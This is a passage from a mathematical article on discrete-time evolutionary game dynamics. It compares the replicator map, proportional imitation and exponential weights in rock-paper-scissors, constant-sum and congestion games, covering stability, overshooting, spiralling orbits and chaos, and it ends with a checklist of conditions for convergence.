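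By standard inequalities, $E$ is zero at the centre and positive at every other state with all three strategies present. The sign of $a^2 - bc$ therefore determines the direction in which $L$ moves.

In continuous time the product $x_1x_2x_3$ does the same job without the division by $m$. Its logarithm changes at the rate

$$(b + c - 2a)\,\big(1 - 3(x_1x_2 + x_2x_3 + x_3x_1)\big),$$

and the second bracket is positive away from the centre. So the centre attracts if $2a < b + c$.

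Both tests compare the payoff for a tie with an average of the payoffs for winning and losing. The differential equation uses the arithmetic mean, $(b + c)/2$, and the discrete map uses the geometric mean, $\sqrt{bc}$. The geometric mean of two different numbers is the smaller one, so the discrete test is harder to pass. The tests would agree if $b = c$, but then the payoffs would be symmetric. With $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, raising the payoff for a win gives every combination that can occur:

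| Payoff for a win, $c$ | Discrete map: the centre | Differential equation: the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | repels | repels |
| 3 | repels | populations circle it |
| 3.5 | repels | attracts |
| 4 | populations circle it | attracts |
| 5 | attracts | attracts |

### An evolutionarily stable state that repels

The row with $c = 3.5$ deserves a closer look, because the centre is an ESS there. For any deviation $v$ whose entries sum to zero,

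$$\sum_i v_i(Av)_i = \Big(a - \frac{b + c}{2}\Big)\sum_i v_i^2 = -0.25\sum_i v_i^2 ,$$

so the equal mixture does better than any group of deviants. Yet the map takes a small deviation $v$ to $v + Av/(a + b + c)$, and the eigenvalues of this linear map are $0.962 \pm 0.333i$. The squared modulus of such a pair is

$$1 + \frac{3(a^2 - bc)}{(a + b + c)^2},$$

which gives a modulus of 1.018. A population near the centre takes about 19 generations to go round it once, and by then it is about 39 per cent further away.

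In 1978, Taylor and Jonker proved that, apart from degenerate cases, an ESS always attracts in continuous time, but showed that it may fail to do so with discrete generations. They attributed the failure to overshooting. In continuous time, the population follows a spiral that is nearly a circle. With discrete generations, it takes a straight step along the tangent, which ends outside the circle. If the spiral's inward pull is too weak to offset this outward error, the population moves away from the ESS.

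In their example, the payoffs are $-\varepsilon$ for a tie, 1 for a win and $-1$ for a loss. Adding the background payoff $C = 1$ gives $a = 1 - \varepsilon$, $b = 0$ and $c = 2$. The test requires $a^2 < bc$, but $bc = 0$ and $a^2$ cannot be negative, so the centre fails it for every $\varepsilon > 0$.

How much overshooting there is depends on $C$. With a background payoff the condition for attraction becomes $(a + C)^2 < (b + C)(c + C)$. If the centre is an ESS, this is the same as

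$$C > \frac{a^2 - bc}{b + c - 2a} .$$

For the payoffs 2, 1 and 3.5, the right-hand side is exactly 1, so the centre attracts with a background payoff of 2 and repels without one. Taylor and Jonker's game needs $C > (1 + \varepsilon^2)/(2\varepsilon)$, which is 5.05 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Hofbauer states that every ESS is asymptotically stable under the map once $C$ is large enough. Adding a constant to remove negative entries can therefore decide whether an equilibrium is stable, although for symmetric payoffs it does not change which fixed points attract.

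A state can also attract without being an ESS. Taylor and Jonker give the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & 5 \\ 5 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 4 & 3 \end{pmatrix},$$

with a fixed point at $(15,\ 11,\ 9)/35$. A small group that uses strategies 1 and 2 in the ratio 18 to 17 earns more than the rest of the population, so the point is not an ESS. But within the group strategy 2 earns much more than strategy 1, the ratio does not last, and the population drifts sideways and spirals back. Taylor and Jonker show this in continuous time. The discrete map agrees, though only just, since without a background payoff its eigenvalues have modulus 0.996.

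The ESS condition neither guarantees nor rules out stability under the discrete map. For non-symmetric payoffs, it is safer to compute the map's eigenvalues.

### The Stein–Ulam map

With $\varepsilon = 0$, Taylor and Jonker's example turns into a map that Paul Stein and Stanisław Ulam had studied on the Los Alamos computers in the 1950s. A win pays 2, a tie 1 and a loss nothing. Mean fitness is $(x_1 + x_2 + x_3)^2 = 1$ at every state, so the division disappears. Numbering the strategies so that 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1 (that is, $a = 1$, $b = 2$, $c = 0$) gives

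$$x_1' = x_1(x_1 + 2x_2), \qquad x_2' = x_2(x_2 + 2x_3), \qquad x_3' = x_3(x_3 + 2x_1) .$$

Barański (2009) remarks in *Omega-limit sets for the Stein-Ulam spiral map* that the spiral map behaves very differently from the 96 other maps in Stein and Ulam's study.

The same formula describes a knockout tournament. Long and Wagner (2019), in *The performance guarantee of randomized perfect voting trees*, fill the first round with candidates at random and let $x_i$ be the probability that candidate $i$ occupies a given place in a round. Candidate $i$ takes a place in the next round if the two places feeding into it both hold $i$, or if they hold $i$ and a candidate that $i$ beats, in either order. With three candidates who beat each other in a cycle, this gives the Stein–Ulam map. Long and Wagner use it to show that, for infinitely many numbers of candidates, random tournaments with very many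 rounds cannot be relied on to pick a winner who beats even a small fixed fraction of the field.

Since $a^2 = 1$ and $bc = 0$, the product $x_1x_2x_3$ falls every generation and every population with all three strategies spirals outwards, unless it starts at the centre. Long and Wagner add that such a spiralling population comes arbitrarily close to each of the three corners infinitely often and spends nearly all its time near them.

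The stays near the corners quickly get longer. When strategy 1 has almost taken over, the share of strategy 3, which beats it, roughly doubles each generation, while the share of strategy 2, which loses to it, collapses. If strategies 1 and 2 start with 0.4995 each and strategy 3 with 0.001, strategy 3 takes 11 generations to pass one half, and by then strategy 2 is down to about $10^{-12}$. Strategy 2 therefore takes about 40 generations to come back, during which strategy 1 falls to about $10^{-198}$. The next return takes some 660 generations and the one after that more than 200,000. If one strategy takes $T$ generations to return, the next takes roughly $T^2/2$. Each long stay lasts longer than all the earlier ones together, so even the average shares over time do not settle.

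These numbers also explain why Long and Wagner warn that simulations of the map must avoid even the smallest rounding error. Ordinary computer arithmetic cannot represent positive numbers below about $10^{-324}$. It would round the vanishing share to zero after a few turns, and the simulated population would then stop at a corner, while the real one would keep moving.

In continuous-time rock–paper–scissors with a repelling centre, every population with all three strategies, except the one at the centre, approaches the entire boundary of the triangle. With discrete generations, the population moves in jumps and could miss parts of the edges. Vallander asked in 1972 which set the population approaches under the Stein–Ulam map, and Barański and Misiurewicz answered in 2009. According to Hofbauer's summary of their two results, the limit set is the whole boundary for typical starting states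 (in a topological sense). But any closed set on the boundary that the map carries to itself, and that meets all three edges, is also the limit set of some orbits. For each such set, some of these orbits start arbitrarily close to any given population.

"Meets an edge" must mean meeting it at a point between the corners. Long and Wagner show that a share can at most double in one generation, so a population moving from one corner to the next cannot skip the middle of the edge. The smallest limit sets consist of the three corners and, on each edge, a single sequence of points leading from one corner to the other. Two populations with nearly equal starting shares may thus approach quite different sets. Kitchens and Misiurewicz (2010), in *Omega-limit sets for spiral maps*, study a related class of maps on a cylinder in which every orbit converges to the base. They find that any finite or countable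 collection of candidate limit sets is the exact list of limit sets for some map in the class, so we can infer little about where orbits accumulate on the boundary from the fact that they spiral to it.

### Two populations with opposed interests

Two populations that share a payoff converge, usually to a pair of pure strategies. The outcome is different in a *constant-sum game*, where one population gains what the other loses. Suppose each population has two strategies. The first population wins an encounter if the strategies match, and the second wins if they differ. The winner earns 2 and the loser earns 1. The only equilibrium is for both populations to be split evenly between their two strategies.

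Let the shares of strategy 1 be $1/2 + u$ and $1/2 + v$. For small deviations,

$$u' = u + \tfrac13 v, \qquad v' = v - \tfrac13 u .$$

The eigenvalues are $1 \pm i/3$, with modulus $\sqrt{10}/3 \approx 1.054$, so the equilibrium repels. With a shared payoff, the two signs would match and the eigenvalues would be real. Here the signs are opposite because the second population does better when it differs from the first, so the strategy frequencies rotate around the equilibrium.

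A product of shares again shows what happens far from the equilibrium. One generation multiplies the product of all four shares by

$$\frac{(2.25 - u^2)(2.25 - v^2)}{(2.25 - 4u^2v^2)^2} .$$

Neither $u^2$ nor $v^2$ exceeds $1/4$, so $4u^2v^2$ is at most $u^2$ and at most $v^2$, and the fraction is at most 1. When all strategies are present, it equals 1 only at the equilibrium. The product therefore falls towards zero and the populations move to the boundary of the square of all pairs, as Hofbauer states for cyclic games of this type. They cannot settle at a corner, where each population uses a single strategy, because one population would always gain by switching.

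Smaller steps do not stop the outward spiral. In continuous time the product of the four shares is constant and populations follow closed curves, so the equilibrium has purely imaginary eigenvalues $\pm i\omega$. A discrete step of size $h$ turns these into $1 \pm ih\omega$, whose modulus exceeds 1 for every $h > 0$. A larger background payoff slows the spiral but cannot reverse it.

### Three update rules in one small game

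Changing the update rule can also break the guarantees. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos compare three rules with the same continuous limit in a *congestion game* with two strategies. The strategies are like two roads that are unpleasant when crowded. A user of road 1 earns $\gamma_1$ on meeting a user of road 2, a user of road 2 earns $\gamma_2$ on meeting a user of road 1, and two users of the same road earn nothing.

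We scale the payoffs so that $\gamma_1 + \gamma_2 = 1$ and write $p = \gamma_1$. If a share $x$ of the population uses road 1, those users earn $p(1 - x)$ and the others earn $(1 - p)x$. The two payoffs are equal at $x = p$, the only equilibrium with both roads in use. In continuous time, every mixed population converges to this equilibrium.

The rules use a step size $\delta$, which measures how strongly one generation responds to payoffs.

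*The linear rule* is the replicator map with background payoff $C = 1/\delta$.

*Proportional imitation* comes from economics. An agent compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen individual and, if the other earns more, copies the other's strategy with probability proportional to the difference. The resulting change in $x_i$ is $\delta x_i\big((Ax)_i - m(x)\big)$, which has no denominator.

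*Exponential weights*, the learning rule, multiplies each share by $e^{\delta (Ax)_i}$ and rescales.

For the congestion game the formulas are as follows, with one step from $x = 0.3$ when $p = 0.45$ and $\delta = 12$.

| Rule | Next share $x'$ | Step from 0.3 | Slope at the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | $\dfrac{x + \delta x(1-x)\,p}{1 + \delta x(1-x)}$ | 0.407 | 0.25 |
| Proportional imitation | $x + \delta x(1-x)(p - x)$ | 0.678 | $-1.97$ |
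| Exponential weights | $\dfrac{x}{x + (1-x)\,e^{\delta(x-p)}}$ | 0.722 | $-1.97$ |

Under the linear formula, the new share is a weighted average of $x$ and $p$, with weights 1 and $\delta x(1-x)$, so it always lies between them. A larger $\delta$ moves the population closer to the equilibrium in one step, but never past it. This is why Falniowski and Mertikopoulos obtain convergence for every step size. The payoffs are symmetric only when $p = 1/2$, but with two strategies the asymmetry does not matter.

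The other two rules have nothing to restrain a long step. Their slope at the equilibrium is $1 - \delta p(1-p)$. A deviation changes sign each generation once this number is negative, and grows once it is below $-1$, which happens when

$$\delta > \frac{2}{p(1-p)} .$$

Both rules converge from every mixed start for $\delta$ up to a threshold. If $\gamma_1 + \gamma_2 = 1$, the threshold is 8.08 for $p = 0.45$, and its lowest value is 8, at $p = 1/2$. If $\gamma_1 + \gamma_2$ is not 1, the threshold is $2(\gamma_1 + \gamma_2)/(\gamma_1\gamma_2)$.

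### From overshooting to chaos

Above the threshold, the two rules differ. Under proportional imitation, $\delta$ has an upper limit, the smaller of $4/p^2$ and $4/(1-p)^2$, because a larger $\delta$ would make a share negative or larger than 1. If $p$ is below $1/3$ or above $2/3$, this limit is below the threshold, so the rule always converges. If $p$ is between $1/3$ and $2/3$, all but countably many populations fail to converge when $\delta$ is above the threshold.

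For $p$ between about 0.444 and 0.556, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos prove that a large enough permitted step produces orbits of every period and *Li–Yorke chaos*. In Li–Yorke chaos, there is an uncountable set of starting states, and the orbits from any two of them come arbitrarily close together and move apart again infinitely often.

Exponential weights have no upper limit on $\delta$. If $p \neq 1/2$, chaos in this sense always appears when $\delta$ is large enough. It never appears when $p = 1/2$, where almost every population instead ends up alternating between a share and its complement once $\delta$ exceeds 8. When $\delta = 12$, for instance, the share alternates between about 93 and 7 per cent.

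The two rules also become chaotic at different values of $\delta$. At $p = 0.45$ both start to alternate between two values at $\delta = 8.08$. Under proportional imitation the period doubles again at about 10.5, and Falniowski and Mertikopoulos detect a cycle of period 3 at 12.5. For exponential weights the corresponding values are about 25 and 55.5.

At the largest permitted step for $p = 1/2$, which is $\delta = 16$, we can see the chaos in a formula. Put $u = 1 - 2x$. Proportional imitation then reads

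$$u' = 4u^3 - 3u ,$$

which is the formula for the cosine of a tripled angle. If $u = \cos\varphi$, the next values are $\cos 3\varphi$, $\cos 9\varphi$ and so on. A difference of one part in a billion between two starting angles grows to order 1 in about 19 generations, and almost every population wanders over the whole range of shares. The payoff matrix is symmetric here, with 0 on the diagonal and $1/2$ elsewhere, so under the linear rule mean fitness would rise and every mixed population would converge to an even split. Only the rule has changed.

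Agents who imitate others may be unable to take such large steps. If each agent looks at one other individual per generation, the probability of copying is $\delta$ times the payoff difference, which can be as large as $p$ or $1 - p$. Since this probability cannot exceed 1, $\delta$ can be at most 2, far below the threshold. Hofbauer interprets the step size in such imitation models as the probability that an individual gets a chance to switch between rounds. Under that interpretation, proportional imitation always converges in the congestion game, and chaos occurs only if agents revise several times before payoffs are updated. Exponential weights have no such limit, because the algorithm's user can set $\delta$ to any value.

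The additive rule also works well in other games if payoffs are small. *On replicator equations with nonlinear payoff functions defined by the Ricker models* (Saburov, 2021) applies it to a game in which each strategy's payoff is a function of its own share, taken from the Ricker model in fisheries research, times a number $\varepsilon$ between $-1$ and 1. If $\varepsilon$ is positive, more common strategies earn more, and those that start out most common eliminate the rest. If $\varepsilon$ is negative, all the strategies present at the start survive.

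### Recent results on exponential weights

Chaos under exponential weights coexists with a surprisingly regular average. Let $y = \ln\big(x/(1-x)\big)$ be the log-odds of strategy 1. In the congestion game,

$$y' = y - \delta(x - p) .$$

Over a complete cycle the changes in $y$ must add up to zero, so the average of $x$ over the cycle is exactly $p$. At $p = 0.45$ and $\delta = 12$, for example, $x$ alternates between about 86 and 4 per cent, so it is never near the equilibrium but averages 45 per cent. *Shift Maps and Statistical Invariants for Some Dynamical Systems* (Kryzhevich and Zhang, 2026) generalises this observation by replacing the log-odds with another suitable function of $x$, which gives a new map whose cycles all have the same average.

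They also describe the chaos for $p \neq 1/2$ in more detail. If $\delta$ is large enough, there are two separate intervals, labelled 0 and 1, such that for every infinite sequence of zeros and ones without two consecutive ones, some starting state visits the intervals in that order. Cycles of every length therefore exist, and the number of states that return to themselves after $n$ steps is at least the $n$th Lucas number, which is 4 for $n = 3$ and 123 for $n = 10$.

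Neither this result nor Li–Yorke chaos implies that most populations behave erratically. The chaotic states may form a set of length zero while a stable cycle attracts nearly all other states, and Kryzhevich and Zhang exclude stable cycles from their count. They also call the exponential map the "replicator map", so a reader could mistakenly apply their chaos theorem to the linear rule, for which it is false.

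Much of the trouble disappears with two players instead of one population. *Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2×2 Games Under The Exponential Weights Dynamic* (Wang, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) studies two players who each have their own mixture and use exponential weights with the same constant step. The game is symmetric in that the players have interchangeable roles, but they can earn different payoffs in an encounter. Let $\varepsilon_1$ be the advantage of strategy 1 over strategy 2 against an opponent who plays 1, and $\varepsilon_2$ the same advantage against an opponent who plays 2.

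If both numbers have the same sign, one strategy is always better, and the players converge to it for any step size. In the congestion game $\varepsilon_1$ is negative and $\varepsilon_2$ positive. Players with different starting mixtures then converge to opposite pure strategies, again for any step size (Wang and colleagues set aside some degenerate starts). Players with identical mixtures converge to the mixed equilibrium if the step is below

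$$\frac{8}{|\varepsilon_1| + |\varepsilon_2|} .$$

For payoffs scaled as above, the denominator is 1 and the bound is 8, the lowest value of $2/(p(1-p))$. Identical players behave exactly like a single population, so the 2025 theorem and the chaos results are consistent. The identical case is exceptional because even the smallest initial difference between the players grows, as it does in the two-population replicator map. By the log-odds formula, when each player responds to the other's share, the gap between their log-odds increases every round by $\delta$ times the gap between their shares.

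If $\varepsilon_1$ is positive and $\varepsilon_2$ negative, the players want to choose the same strategy. They converge for any step size if both initially favour the same one. If they initially favour different ones, the convergence proof by Wang and colleagues requires the bound on the step size. Their results do not cover constant-sum games like the one above, whose only equilibrium is mixed. With two strategies, the players' roles in such games cannot be interchangeable. Exponential weights with a constant step size also drift to the boundary in these games.

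### When smaller steps bring more cycles

If the step is small enough, any rule behaves like its continuous limit at an equilibrium whose eigenvalues in continuous time have negative real parts. In other cases, even with a small step, the population may get close to the equilibrium without converging.

Hofbauer's slides include a rule in which part of the population switches to the best reply to the current state, $\mathrm{BR}(x)$:

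$$x' = \frac{x + h\,\mathrm{BR}(x)}{1 + h} .$$

In zero-sum rock–paper–scissors, the continuous version converges to the centre, while the discrete version repels populations from the centre and keeps them in a ring around it. The distance from the centre to the ring's outer edge shrinks only like $\sqrt h$, where $h$ is the step size, so halving that distance requires a step one quarter the size. The ring contains cycles of length 3, 6, 9 and so on, each of which exists once $h$ is below a certain value. Cycles of length 3 and 6 exist at $h = 1$, and cycles of length 9 also exist at $h = 0.3$. As $h$ decreases, the population ends up closer to equilibrium, but its movement becomes harder to predict.

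Imitation can have the same effect. If agents observe two or more others before they switch, the mixed equilibrium of a cyclic two-population game attracts in continuous time. With discrete steps it repels, because the continuous-time convergence is too weak at the equilibrium to offset the overshooting. For small $h$, a closed curve with a radius of order $\sqrt h$ surrounds the equilibrium.

### A checklist

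Before applying the checks, it is worth testing whether rescaling the columns of $A$ can make it symmetric. If multiplying each column $j$ by some positive number $k_j$ does so, then the adjusted shares $x_j/k_j$, rescaled to sum to 1, follow the replicator map for the symmetric matrix. The adjusted shares therefore converge, and so do the original shares. The mean fitness that rises is that of the symmetric game, evaluated at the adjusted shares. For example, the prisoner's dilemma with rows $(3, 1)$ and $(4, 2)$ becomes symmetric when its second column is multiplied by 4. With three strategies and positive payoffs, suitable $k_j$ exist exactly when $a_{12}a_{23}a_{31} = a_{13}a_{32}a_{21}$. In rock–paper–scissors this would require $b^3 = c^3$, so no rescaling works.

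The guarantees of rising mean fitness and convergence to a single state apply if the model passes four checks:

1. **Symmetric payoffs.** $a_{ij} = a_{ji}$ for every pair of strategies. Otherwise a population with three or more strategies may never settle.
2. **Non-negative payoffs.** All entries are at least zero once the update rule's background payoff is added, and mean fitness is positive at the start.
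3. **One population, or two with a shared payoff.** Two populations with opposed interests can spiral away from their only equilibrium at every step size.
4. **The linear rule.** The model uses the replicator map, with or without a background payoff. Proportional imitation and exponential weights need a limit on the step size even when payoffs are symmetric.
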